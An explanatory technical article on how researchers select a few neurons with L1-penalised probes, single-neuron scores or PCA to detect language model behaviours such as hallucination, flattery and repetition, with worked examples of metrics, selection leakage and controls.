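# Predicting language model behaviour from a few neurons chosen by a classifier

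## What is being predicted, and from which numbers inside the model?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which anyone with a copy of the model can record while it runs. Researchers train simple classifiers on these recordings to detect when a model is doing something its users would want to know about, such as confidently stating a falsehood (hallucination), flattering the user, or getting stuck repeating itself.

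Some researchers claim that very few of the numbers inside a model are needed to predict its behaviour. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) selected fewer than one neuron in a thousand in each of six models. Using only those neurons, they could distinguish made-up answers from correct ones, usually with accuracy well above chance. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older and more general tool, condenses the same recorded numbers without using information about which answers were made up. Comparing the two methods requires knowing what the numbers are and exactly what the classifier predicts.

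### Inside one feed-forward layer

Most of today's language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each contain an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP layer). Attention layers carry information from one token to another, while feed-forward layers work on each token separately. Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that runs through the whole stack. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum of the token's starting vector and the output of every layer so far. Many papers call the residual stream at a given depth the hidden state.

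Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, will serve as the example. Its residual stream is 2,560 numbers wide. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) sets out the order of operations in a Gemma 3 block, and for one token the feed-forward part goes like this:

1. A normalisation step rescales the residual-stream vector to a standard size. Call the result $x$.
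2. Two learned matrices, the gate $W_{\text{gate}}$ and the up-projection $W_{\text{up}}$, each turn $x$ into 10,240 numbers.
3. The gate's numbers pass through a curve called GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and flattens strongly negative ones to nearly zero. The layer then multiplies the two lists entry by entry: $z = \text{GELU}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}x)$. Each of the 10,240 entries of $z$ is the activation of one neuron.
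4. A third matrix, the down-projection, turns $z$ back into 2,560 numbers: $h = W_{\text{down}}z$.
5. After another normalisation, the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

A neuron's activation can be negative, and the gate determines whether the up-projection's value gets through. Suppose the gate gives 2 and the up-projection gives −3. GELU of 2 is about 1.95, and multiplying that by −3 gives an activation of about −5.9. If the gate gives −3 instead, GELU returns about −0.004 and the activation is about 0.01.

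The down-projection holds one column of 2,560 fixed numbers for each neuron, and the layer's output is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. A neuron with a high activation can still change the residual stream very little if the numbers in its column are small. Gao and colleagues therefore give their classifier each neuron's contribution score (CETT) instead of its raw activation. This score is the length of the vector the neuron adds, divided by the length of the layer's whole output.

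The gate is a fairly recent addition. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared several gated layers with the older kind, which has one input projection instead of two. Most of the gated layers predicted missing text better with the same number of parameters, though Shazeer offered no explanation. Some of the neuron literature examines older models without a gate, where a neuron's activation is the output of the nonlinear curve. In both designs, the activation is the number just before the down-projection.

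One reason to look at individual neurons, even though the residual stream is four times narrower, is that the residual stream's coordinates have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream and adjust every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. The entry-by-entry operations in step 3 rule out that kind of rotation for neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) argue in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that this makes a single neuron more likely to mean something by itself, but they also found many early-layer neurons that respond to large collections of unrelated phrases.

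Gemma 3 4B has 34 such layers of 10,240 neurons each, or 348,160 neurons in total. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) worked with this number in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, when they repeated the hallucination experiment on this model. Each neuron has one activation per token, so an answer of twenty tokens yields nearly seven million activations.

### Labels, probes and scores

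To train a classifier on these numbers, a researcher needs examples in which the behaviour occurs and examples in which it does not, each marked with a yes-or-no behaviour label. Gao and colleagues asked a model each trivia question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or wrong every time, until they had 1,000 of each. They left out questions on which the model declined to answer. Cavus and colleagues also sampled ten responses, but their automatic judge counted a refusal as an incorrect answer, so a model that says ten times that it does not know is labelled as hallucinating. Both papers call the positive class hallucination, but their classifiers learn different labels.

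A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to predict such a label. It is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. With more than 300,000 weights and a couple of thousand examples, a probe can fit its training data perfectly by chance, so only its performance on held-out examples, which were not used in training, counts.

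Suppose a held-out test has six answers. The three hallucinated ones score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three correct ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. If any score above 0.5 counts as a hallucination, the probe misses the hallucinated answer at 0.4 and wrongly flags the correct one at 0.6, so its accuracy is four out of six, or 67%. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC) needs no cut-off. It is the chance that a random positive example, here a hallucinated answer, scores above a random negative one. The hallucinated answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

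If all six scores are halved, none is above 0.5 and accuracy drops to 50%, but the AUROC stays the same because the order does. Gao and colleagues switched from accuracy to AUROC for this reason when they moved their probes from chat models to the underlying base models, where activations differ in size. Accuracy also makes a probe look better than it is when one class is rare. If nine answers in ten are correct, a probe that labels every answer correct is 90% accurate but has an AUROC of 0.5.

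Cavus and colleagues compare two different measures when they report that their gap of 0.311 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, exceeds the original gap of about 0.149. Their gap is an AUROC of 0.811 minus the 0.5 expected from guessing. The original gap is a difference in accuracy on Gemma 3 4B, 76.9% with the chosen neurons against 62.0% with the same number of random ones. Because the measures and baselines differ, the sizes of the gaps can't be used to tell which probe was better. The closest match in the newer paper is a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 71.2%, slightly below the original 76.9%.

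### Which tokens to read

A probe takes one vector per example, and an answer has one vector per token. The common remedy is to choose a token span and average each activation over it:

$$\bar a_j = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} a_{j,t}$$

where $a_{j,t}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on token $t$ and $A$ is the span. Some researchers take the value at the last token alone, or the highest value anywhere in the span.

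If a neuron has an activation of 4 on one token of a twenty-token response and 0 on the rest, its average over the response is 0.2, which is easy to lose among other fluctuations. Its average over a two-token span that includes that token is 2. This matters for factual questions because a response such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney" goes wrong in one place. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) tracked the signal for wrong answers from the question to the end of the response and found it strongest at the answer tokens. So Gao and colleagues have another model, GPT-4o, mark the answer tokens, and they average contribution scores over those. They use the remaining tokens to form a second vector, which serves as a non-hallucination example in training. Anyone who uses the probe later must also find the answer tokens first.

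The best span depends on the behaviour and on whether the probe must work on data unlike its training data. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), probes for compliance averaged an AUROC of 0.952 over twenty domains when they used the last token, 0.932 with the average over the response and 0.853 with the average over all tokens, including the prompt. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that averaging hurt performance for truthfulness but not for the sentiment of reviews, perhaps because sentiment is spread over the whole text. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested probes on data unlike their training data and got the most robust results from the response average, although the last response token did about as well on familiar data. All of these probes used a layer's whole vector, so the findings apply to a few neurons only by analogy,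 but they are enough reason to distrust any comparison of two neuron sets that used different spans.

Averaging over a passage also obscures what a neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a neuron that seems to detect French, which after averaging is indistinguishable from one that is active only on French nouns.

### Three tasks that go by the name of prediction

The span also determines what kind of prediction a probe makes, because it sets how much of the model's output already exists when the probe runs.

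Some probes detect a property of the input. Gurnee and colleagues trained theirs to classify whether a passage is in French, whether a file is Python code, or what tense a verb is in. These labels describe text that someone else wrote, so the model need not have generated any output.

Other probes, including the hallucination probes, recognise a behaviour while it is under way. *H-Neurons* describes predicting whether a model will produce a hallucinated response, but it uses activations from the answer tokens, by which point the model has already written the false name or date. Such a probe cannot warn that a hallucination is coming, though it can flag the answer before the user relies on it.

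Forecasting uses activations recorded before the behaviour begins. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 444 programming tasks and recorded its hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before it wrote any code. A probe on that one vector predicted whether the code would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from every coordinate, the probe still reached 0.842. He did not correct for difficulty, though, and the tasks ranged from easy to hard. The probe may therefore be detecting the difficulty of the task, which is a property of the input, even though the pass/fail label is only known after generation.

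*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) took responses that had not yet stated an answer after 48 tokens and used the hidden states to predict whether the eventual answer would be right. Such a prediction is useful only where it improves on one made from the text alone. The hidden states gave an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.641 for a simple word-frequency classifier that saw only the text. A fine-tuned language model given the same text did better than that classifier, and the hidden states did not outperform every text-only method.

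*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) groups probes for factuality, hallucination and refusal as predictors of the current run. The grouping is reasonable, but it hides how much harder some of these tasks are than others. An AUROC of 0.85 would be poor for detecting French text but good for predicting the model's behaviour before it has written anything.

### Keeping coordinates or mixing them

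There are two ways to get from 348,160 numbers to a few. One is selection, which keeps some activation coordinates unchanged and discards the rest. This is often done with an L1 penalty, a term added to the training loss that pushes most of a probe's weights to exactly zero. On Gemma 3 4B, Gao and colleagues kept about 0.1 neurons per thousand, or roughly 35. Cavus and colleagues kept between 4 and 9, depending on the question set.

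PCA instead forms new numbers, each a weighted sum of all the old ones, with weights that follow the directions in which the activations vary most. Suppose three neurons have activations of 3, 6 and 3. Selection might keep only the second neuron's 6. A principal component with weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 would equal 2 + 4 + 1 = 7. Either way one number remains, but computing the 7 requires reading all three neurons. Computing ten principal components of the full model likewise requires reading all 348,160 neurons.

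Small sets of neurons have practical advantages. A monitor that reads 35 numbers per token needs little compute, and its logs need little storage. A person can also inspect 35 neurons by hand, looking up the passages on which each is most active. Researchers can also change the activity of specific neurons. Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of their chosen neurons by factors from 0 to 3 while the model ran, to see whether its behaviour would change.

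## How does a classifier choose a small set of neurons?

An ordinary logistic-regression probe gives nearly every neuron some weight. Researchers get a small set either by adding an L1 penalty, as Gao and colleagues did for hallucination, or by scoring each neuron separately and training a probe on the highest-scoring few.

### Why the L1 penalty gives exact zeros

Write $x_i$ for the list of neuron values on example $i$, $y_i$ for its label (1 or 0) and $\theta$ for the probe's weights. The probe's probability for the behaviour is $\sigma(\theta^\top x_i)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises

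$$-\sum_i \Big[y_i \log \sigma(\theta^\top x_i) + (1-y_i)\log\big(1-\sigma(\theta^\top x_i)\big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

The first sum is the logistic loss, which grows when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The second is the L1 penalty. Most software takes $C = 1/\lambda$ instead of $\lambda$, so a small $C$ means a strong penalty.

A simpler problem shows why some weights are exactly zero. If squared error replaces the logistic loss, and the neurons are uncorrelated and equally scaled, each weight $w$ can be found separately by minimising $\tfrac12(w-r)^2 + \lambda|w|$, where $r$ is the weight the neuron would get without a penalty. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and $r = 0.5$, the slope for positive $w$ is $w - 0.5 + 0.3$, which reaches zero at $w = 0.2$. With the same $\lambda$ and $r = 0.2$, the slope is $w + 0.1$ for positive $w$ and $w - 0.5$ for negative $w$.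 The expression therefore decreases as $w$ moves towards zero from either side, so its minimum is at exactly zero.

The general rule, known as soft-thresholding, is to move every raw weight towards zero by $\lambda$ and stop at zero:

$$w = \operatorname{sign}(r)\,\max(|r| - \lambda,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.3, an L1 penalty turns raw weights of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 into 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0. An L2 penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w^2$ with $\lambda = 0.3$ instead divides every weight by 1.3, giving 0.69, 0.38, 0.15 and −0.08. None of these weights reaches zero because the L2 penalty's pull weakens as a weight shrinks, whereas the L1 penalty's pull stays constant.

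Logistic regression has no such formula, and a solver approaches the answer in steps. A similar condition holds at the end, though. Neuron $j$ keeps a weight of zero as long as

$$\Big|\sum_i x_{ij}\,(y_i - p_i)\Big| \le \lambda$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the rest of the probe gives to example $i$. The sum measures how closely the neuron tracks the errors that the other neurons leave behind. A neuron that predicts well by itself can therefore stay out because a similar neuron is already in.

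The penalty also shrinks the weights it keeps, as when 0.9 became 0.6. Many researchers therefore use the L1 probe only to pick neurons, then train a new probe on them. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), for example, adjusts the L1 strength until the probe keeps a target share of coordinates, then trains an L2 probe on those coordinates and reports that probe's results. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, score new answers with the L1 probe's weights.

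The elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties, $\lambda_1\sum_j|\theta_j| + \lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2$. Suppose two neurons always have identical values and their weights must add up to 0.6. The L1 penalty is the same whether one neuron gets all 0.6 or each gets 0.3. The sum of squares is 0.36 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, so the elastic net keeps both neurons and gives each a weight of 0.3.

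In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues used this method on BERT, an early Google model that encodes text instead of writing it, and on three other models of the same period. They chose the two penalty strengths using a score that rises when the top-ranked 20% of coordinates do much better than the bottom 20%, and falls when the penalties reduce the full probe's accuracy. They then ranked the coordinates by absolute weight and retrained on the top of the list, adding 1% of the coordinates at a time until accuracy was within a set tolerance of the full probe's. For labelling parts of speech in BERT, a tolerance of half a percentage point gave 400 of 9,984 coordinates, and two points gave 250.

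### Scoring neurons one at a time

Ranking methods skip the joint fit:

1. Compute a score for each neuron from the training examples.
2. Keep the $k$ neurons with the highest scores.
3. Train an ordinary logistic regression on those $k$.

The simplest score is the absolute difference between a neuron's average activations in the two classes, which favours neurons with large activations. Suppose neuron A averages 10 on hallucinated answers and 8 on correct ones, with a standard deviation of 10 within each class, while neuron B averages 1.0 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A scores 2 and B scores 0.8, so A ranks higher even though it is much noisier. The F-statistic compares the variation between classes with the variation within them. For classes of equal size, it is proportional to the square of the ratio of the difference to the standard deviation. This squared ratio is 0.04 for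 A and 16 for B, so B ranks higher.

A researcher can also rank neurons by how far each neuron's AUROC is from 0.5. Distance matters because a neuron that predicts the absence of the behaviour scores well below 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the activations, so a few extreme values can't dominate it.

None of these scores detects a neuron whose activation can either rise or fall on hallucinated answers. If a neuron's activation is 0 on correct answers and is equally often −4 and +4 on hallucinated ones, its average is 0 in both classes and its AUROC is 0.5. Mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's value reduces uncertainty about the label, gives this neuron a high score. But the logistic regression in step 3 can't use it, because a single weight can only make the predicted probability of hallucination rise or fall as activation increases. The neuron then takes up one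 of the $k$ places without helping the classifier.

Decision trees can split a neuron's range at several points. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) selects neurons with XGBoost, a method that adds up many small trees, and keeps every neuron that improves at least one split. It uses 100 rounds of training and a maximum tree depth of three. For a yes-or-no label, each round adds one tree with at most seven splits, so the method can keep at most 700 neurons per layer in any model.

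The more serious weakness of ranking is that some neurons are useful only together. Suppose neuron A responds both to hallucination and to the length of the answer, and neuron B responds to length alone:

| Answer | Neuron A | Neuron B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, short | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hallucinated, long | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Correct, short | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, long | 5 | 5 | 0 |

B averages 2.5 in both classes and by itself carries no information about the label, so every single-neuron score ranks it last. A alone has an AUROC of 0.75. Subtracting B from A removes the effect of length and separates the classes perfectly. An L1 probe can find this pair if the penalty is weak enough, because it fits all the weights together.

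### Searching for the best combination

The direct way to find useful combinations is to try every set of $k$ neurons. This is impractical because one Gemma 3 4B layer of 10,240 neurons has about 52 million pairs and 179 billion triples. Gurnee and colleagues instead used a cutting-plane algorithm, which repeatedly lowers an upper bound on how well any set of $k$ neurons could perform until the best set found so far reaches it. That set is then provably the best on the training data, though not necessarily on new data.

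The proof also covers only the neurons included in the search. To keep the running time down, Gurnee and colleagues gave the algorithm only the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference, which would have excluded neuron B. They also stopped it after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached for larger $k$.

They also proposed adaptive thresholding, which trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest absolute weights, retrains on them, and repeats with fewer neurons each time. B can survive the early rounds because A is still in the set and makes B useful to the probe. The method isn't guaranteed to find the best set, and a neuron dropped in one round doesn't return, but a single run produces sets of many sizes.

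Gurnee and colleagues compared most of these methods on more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of flagged examples that are positive with the share of positive examples that the probe flags. The runtimes also come from their paper.

| Method | F1, 1 neuron | F1, 8 neurons | Seconds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 | Nearly everything specific to the label |
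| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 | Quiet but reliable neurons; combinations |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 | Neurons that move both ways; combinations |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 | Combinations |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 | Neurons similar to one already in |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 | Anything outside the first 50 |

L1 does slightly worse than the others with one neuron, because it gives its largest weight to the neuron that adds most to a joint fit, which may not be the best one to use alone. With eight neurons it does best, as expected if combinations of neurons matter, but its lead is only 1.6 points over a method that takes a fraction of a second.

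The comparison probably understates what joint methods can do. Before running any method, Gurnee and colleagues cut each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference, which removes many neurons like B. Most of the properties, such as language or word type, were also ones that a single neuron can often predict well. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the mean difference when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for comparing many set sizes, and exact search when a guarantee is necessary.

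### Raw activations or contribution scores

Before any of these methods can run, the researcher has to decide which number represents each neuron. The raw activation is the obvious choice. The contribution score that Gao and colleagues use is

$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\|z_{j,t}\,w_j\|}{\|h_t\|} = \frac{|z_{j,t}|\,\|w_j\|}{\|h_t\|}$$

where $z_{j,t}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on token $t$, $w_j$ is the neuron's column in the down-projection, $h_t$ is the layer's output and the double bars mean length. Suppose the layer's output has length 10. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a column of length 0.5 scores 0.1. A neuron with an activation of 8 and a column of length 0.05 scores 0.04, although its raw activation is four times larger.

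Gao and colleagues describe the score as the fraction of the information flow attributable to a neuron, but the scores in a layer don't add to 1, because neurons can cancel each other. If one neuron adds 3 units in some direction and another removes 2, the output has length 1 and the scores are 3 and 2. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of repetition and flattery in 23 models, defines a signed version that gives 3 and −2 here and always sums to 1. Its experiments, however, use an unsigned score that matches Gao and colleagues' except for a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

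Contribution scores have no sign, and this affects which neurons a probe can use. A neuron that jumps to either −4 or +4 on hallucinated answers is useless to a linear probe that reads raw activations, but its contribution score is high on hallucinated answers and zero on correct ones. A neuron at +4 on hallucinated answers and −4 on correct ones separates them perfectly by raw activation, but its contribution score is the same for both if the layer's output stays the same size.

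### Positive weights only, or all nonzero ones

After training an L1 probe, researchers use its weights to decide which neurons count as selected. Cavus and colleagues keep every neuron with a nonzero weight. Wang and colleagues keep only neurons with positive weights in their main experiments, and use those with negative weights to study the opposite of the behaviour. Gao and colleagues define hallucination neurons by nonzero weights in their main text, but use positive weights in their methods section and in the experiments that alter activations.

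A positive weight means that a higher input makes the behaviour more likely according to the probe. Keeping only the neurons with positive weights is sensible for someone who wants to turn neurons down and see whether the behaviour fades, but it leaves out the negative weights that the probe also relies on. In the example of answer length, the probe gives A a positive weight and B a negative one, and keeping only A lowers the AUROC from 1 to 0.75. The accuracy of the whole probe therefore doesn't show how well the positive neurons predict the behaviour on their own.

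The sign of a weight also depends on the classifier's input and on which class is labelled 1. If a neuron's activation falls from −1 to −5 when the model hallucinates, the weight on its raw activation will tend to be negative and the weight on its contribution score positive. Gao and colleagues label hallucinated answers 1 in their text but faithful answers 1 in their formula. This is presumably a misprint, but anyone who followed the formula and kept the positive weights would select neurons that predict faithful answers instead of hallucinated ones.

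The choice of negative examples matters too. Gao and colleagues use averages over non-answer tokens for two-thirds of their negative class and correct answers for the other third. They include the correct answers to rule out neurons that respond to any factual claim. But a neuron that is equally active on all answer tokens, true or false, and inactive elsewhere would still separate the positive examples from two-thirds of the negative ones. Its AUROC would be 0.83 on the training data, so the probe could give it a positive weight, but 0.5 on the final test, which uses only answer tokens. Some of the selected neurons could be of this kind. Repeating the selection on answer tokens alone would show how many.

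### What determines the size of the set

The L1 penalty grows with the size of each weight, and the weight a neuron needs depends on the scale of its values. If a neuron's values are 100 times smaller, it needs a weight 100 times larger to have the same effect on the probe's score, so its penalty is 100 times larger. Standardisation removes this difference by subtracting each neuron's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, but it also magnifies rare events. A neuron that equals 1 on one example in a thousand and 0 on the rest has a standardised value of about 32 on that one example, and the probe can use this value to memorise the example's label.

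Standardisation also cancels the column length in a neuron's contribution score. The length is a fixed number that multiplies the score on every token, so dividing by the standard deviation removes it. Only the absolute value and the division by the layer's output remain. Column length therefore affects an L1 probe only if the inputs are not standardised. Gao and colleagues describe no standardisation step.

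For the same reason, a value of $C$ is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the inputs. In a layer of 10,240 neurons whose output vectors point in unrelated directions, the squared contribution scores add up to about 1, so a typical score is about 0.01. A penalty that is mild for standardised inputs is therefore severe for scores this small.

Wang and colleagues also selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B. With $C = 1$, they kept 26 for repetition and 54 for flattery. Gao and colleagues kept about 35 for hallucination, and Cavus and colleagues kept at most 10. The papers differ in their inputs, labels and rules for counting a neuron, and any of these could produce the gap, so the counts don't establish that flattery involves more of the model than hallucination does.

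Researchers also choose $C$ in different ways. Cavus and colleagues fixed it at 1. Gao and colleagues tried a range of values and chose the one that maximized the sum of the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's accuracy on trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed. Their set of neurons therefore depends partly on a criterion unrelated to prediction.

In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) looked for the coordinates in BERT's hidden states that distinguish AI-written from human text. For stability, they picked the combination of $C$ and sample size for which repeated selections overlapped most, provided that each selection kept at least 50 coordinates. This gave $C = 0.005$ and an average of 58 to 85 coordinates per selection, depending on which model had written the text. Because of the minimum of 50, this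 procedure could hardly have shown that ten coordinates were enough.

In the soft-thresholding example, the penalty directly controls how many neurons the classifier keeps. With the same four raw weights, thresholds of 1, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 keep 0, 2, 3 and 4 neurons respectively.

Increasing the sample size has a similar effect to increasing $C$, because the logistic loss is a sum over examples and the penalty is not. Copying every example once doubles the loss but not the penalty, which is equivalent to doubling $C$. New examples have this effect too, and they also make weak but real signals easier to distinguish from noise. At a fixed $C$, the probe therefore tends to keep more neurons when the dataset is larger. Cavus and colleagues note that their strict labelling left them with fewer training examples, which may be one reason why their sets are so small. Barring exact ties, an L1 probe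 also keeps no more neurons than it has training examples.

### More neurons than examples

A probe on all of Gemma 3 4B's neurons has 348,160 weights to fit perhaps 2,000 training examples. It can therefore fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, unless some examples' activations are exact linear combinations of others'. Without a penalty, the logistic loss then has no minimum, because once the probe separates the classes, doubling every weight moves its predicted probabilities closer to 0 or 1 and lowers the loss further. Getting a definite set of weights requires a penalty or stopping training early.

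To measure how much their probes could memorise, Durrani and colleagues gave each distinct word a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict the tags. By their figures, a probe on all of BERT's coordinates was right about 82% of the time on the random tags, against 96% on real parts of speech. With the 400 selected coordinates, accuracy on the random tags dropped to about 64%, while accuracy on the real ones hardly changed. A probe on fewer coordinates can memorise less, though it evidently still memorises some of the tags.

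Their test text was separate from the training text but shared many words with it, so a classifier could still get some answers right by memorising words. For hallucination probes, the precaution equivalent to splitting by word is to keep all responses to one question, and all vectors from one response, together in either the training set or the test set.

### Choosing neurons without the test examples

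Cross-validation is a common way to get held-out results from a limited dataset. The researcher divides the examples into, say, five parts (folds), trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. If the neurons were chosen beforehand using all the examples, the test labels have already influenced the probe. This is called selection leakage, and with hundreds of thousands of candidate neurons it can make noise look predictive.

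Suppose each of 348,160 neurons is on or off at random with equal probability, and 20 examples have random labels. A given neuron has a 21 in 1,048,576 chance of matching at least 19 of the 20 labels, so about seven neurons will do so by luck. If someone picks these seven using all 20 examples and then cross-validates, each will be right at least 95% of the time over the test folds, however the folds are drawn, even though its expected accuracy on new examples is 50%.

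If we choose the neurons on 15 examples and hold out five, about eleven neurons will match all 15 training labels. Each of them will match two or three of the five held-out labels on average, the same as guessing.

More data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 examples, half of them positive, and 348,160 independent neurons that contain only normally distributed noise. By chance, the 35 neurons with the largest mean differences will each differ between the classes by about 0.18 standard deviations. Each difference is small, but a probe adds up all 35. If the selection used all 2,000 examples, cross-validation would give an AUROC of roughly 0.77 and an accuracy of about 70%. The inflation would be smaller with real neurons, because they are correlated and so give fewer independent chances for a large difference to arise, but a leaked result of this size would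 still be easy to mistake for a real finding.

The remedy is to repeat the whole selection inside each training fold, including any standardisation, preliminary filtering and choice of $C$. Choosing $C$ requires a further split within the training fold. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which studies a related kind of unit, likewise uses only the training split to pick the one or five units that its probes take as input.

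Blicharz and Grunwald also repeated their selection on the training data of each fold, using five folds for each of three random splits, which gave 15 selections. They defined a stable set of the coordinates that appeared in at least 12 of them. Every text had been in the training data for 12 of the 15 selections, so none of the original texts can provide an independent test of the stable set. The resulting bias is probably small, because they had 7,500 texts for only 9,216 coordinates and any two selections shared most of their members, but only a test on new texts can confirm this.

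Choosing which layer to report can also cause leakage. In their comparison, Gurnee and colleagues give results for the best layer for each property, and they choose that layer by the same out-of-sample F1 they report. This raises every method's score a little, including that of random neurons.

One control that helps catch these problems is to shuffle the labels and rerun everything from the first filtering step onwards, as Wang and colleagues describe. The AUROC should then be near 0.5, and a clearly higher value suggests a leak. Shuffling only after the neurons have been chosen would miss the leak.

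The other is to train the same probe on random neurons. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that researchers commonly rank neurons with a probe and then judge the ranking with that same probe. This confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, because a strong probe can do well even on poorly chosen neurons. Comparing the selected neurons with random ones shows how much of the accuracy comes from the selection, provided both sets come from the same layers, since some layers are more informative than others. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) uses 250 random sets for each set size, each with the same number of neurons from every layer as the selected set. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons did better than the random average for every model and every size from 4 to 256. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that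 invite common misconceptions, the result depended on the model and the size.

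## How does PCA differ from choosing neurons with labels?

L1 probes and single-neuron scores select neurons using the labels. PCA depends only on how much the activations vary, so it can miss a neuron that predicts a behaviour well but varies little.

### The steps of PCA

Write $x_i$ for the values of $d$ neurons on example $i$, out of $n$ examples.

1. Centre the data by subtracting each neuron's average over all examples: $\tilde x_i = x_i - \bar x$.
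2. Form the covariance matrix $S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \tilde x_i \tilde x_i^\top$. Its diagonal holds each neuron's variance, and its other entries measure how closely each pair of neurons rises and falls together.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $S$, which are directions $v$ of length 1 with $Sv = \lambda v$. The number $\lambda$ is the variance of the data along $v$. The eigenvector with the largest $\lambda$ is the first principal component, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the earlier ones.
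4. Project each example onto the components. Its score on component $v$ is $v^\top \tilde x_i$, a weighted sum of all $d$ centred values.

A component's explained variance is its $\lambda$ divided by the sum of all the $\lambda$s. If two neurons each have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, the first component gives both a weight of 0.71 and has a variance of 9. The second has weights of 0.71 and −0.71 and a variance of 1, so the first component explains 90% of the variance. If the neurons are 2 and 1 above their averages on an example, that example scores 2.1 on the first component.

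PCA does not use the labels, so shuffling them would not change any component. The sign of a component is arbitrary, because the data have the same variance along $v$ and $-v$. We therefore need some labelled examples to find out which end of a component is associated with hallucination.

The first $k$ principal components reconstruct the original activations with the lowest squared error of any set of $k$ fixed directions. A good reconstruction can still lose the information that predicts a behaviour.

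### A predictive neuron with little variance

Suppose neuron A has a variance of 100 and the same average on hallucinated and correct answers. Neuron B averages +1 on hallucinated answers and −1 on correct ones, with a variance of 1 within each class. The classes are equal in size, the neurons are uncorrelated, and their values within each class follow a normal distribution.

B's total variance is 2, of which 1 comes from the spread within the classes and 1 from the gap between their averages. The first principal component is therefore A alone, which explains 100/102, or 98%, of the variance but has an AUROC of 0.5. For two normal distributions with the same spread, AUROC is $\Phi(\text{gap}/(\sqrt2 \times \text{standard deviation}))$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. For B this is $\Phi(2/\sqrt2)$, or about 0.92. Given enough examples, any of the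 label-based methods would rank B above A.

Standardising stops A from dominating the first component, but it doesn't make the first component match B. Both neurons now have a variance of 1, while A still has an AUROC of 0.5 and B still has 0.92. Every direction has the same variance, so there is no unique first component. In a real sample, a small chance correlation between A and B makes each component an equal mixture of the two neurons, with an AUROC of about 0.79.

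### When PCA finds the label direction

PCA can find the direction that separates the classes, provided the classes are far enough apart. The covariance matrix splits into two parts:

$$S = W + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^\top$$

Here $W$ is the average covariance within the classes, $\pi$ is the share of positive examples, and $\delta$ is the difference between the two class averages. Suppose the direction of $\delta$ is one of the eigenvectors of $W$, with a within-class variance of $w_\delta$. The class difference then adds variance along that direction and no other, so it becomes the first component when

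$$w_\delta + \pi(1-\pi)\|\delta\|^2 > w_{\max}$$

where $w_{\max}$ is the largest within-class variance at right angles to it. If the direction of $\delta$ isn't an eigenvector of $W$, the first component is a compromise between $\delta$ and the directions in which examples of the same class vary most.

In the example of A and B, the condition is $1 + \delta^2/4 > 100$, so the gap between B's averages has to exceed 19.9. If the averages were +3 and −3, B would separate the classes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99999, but the first component would still be A, which would explain 91% of the variance.

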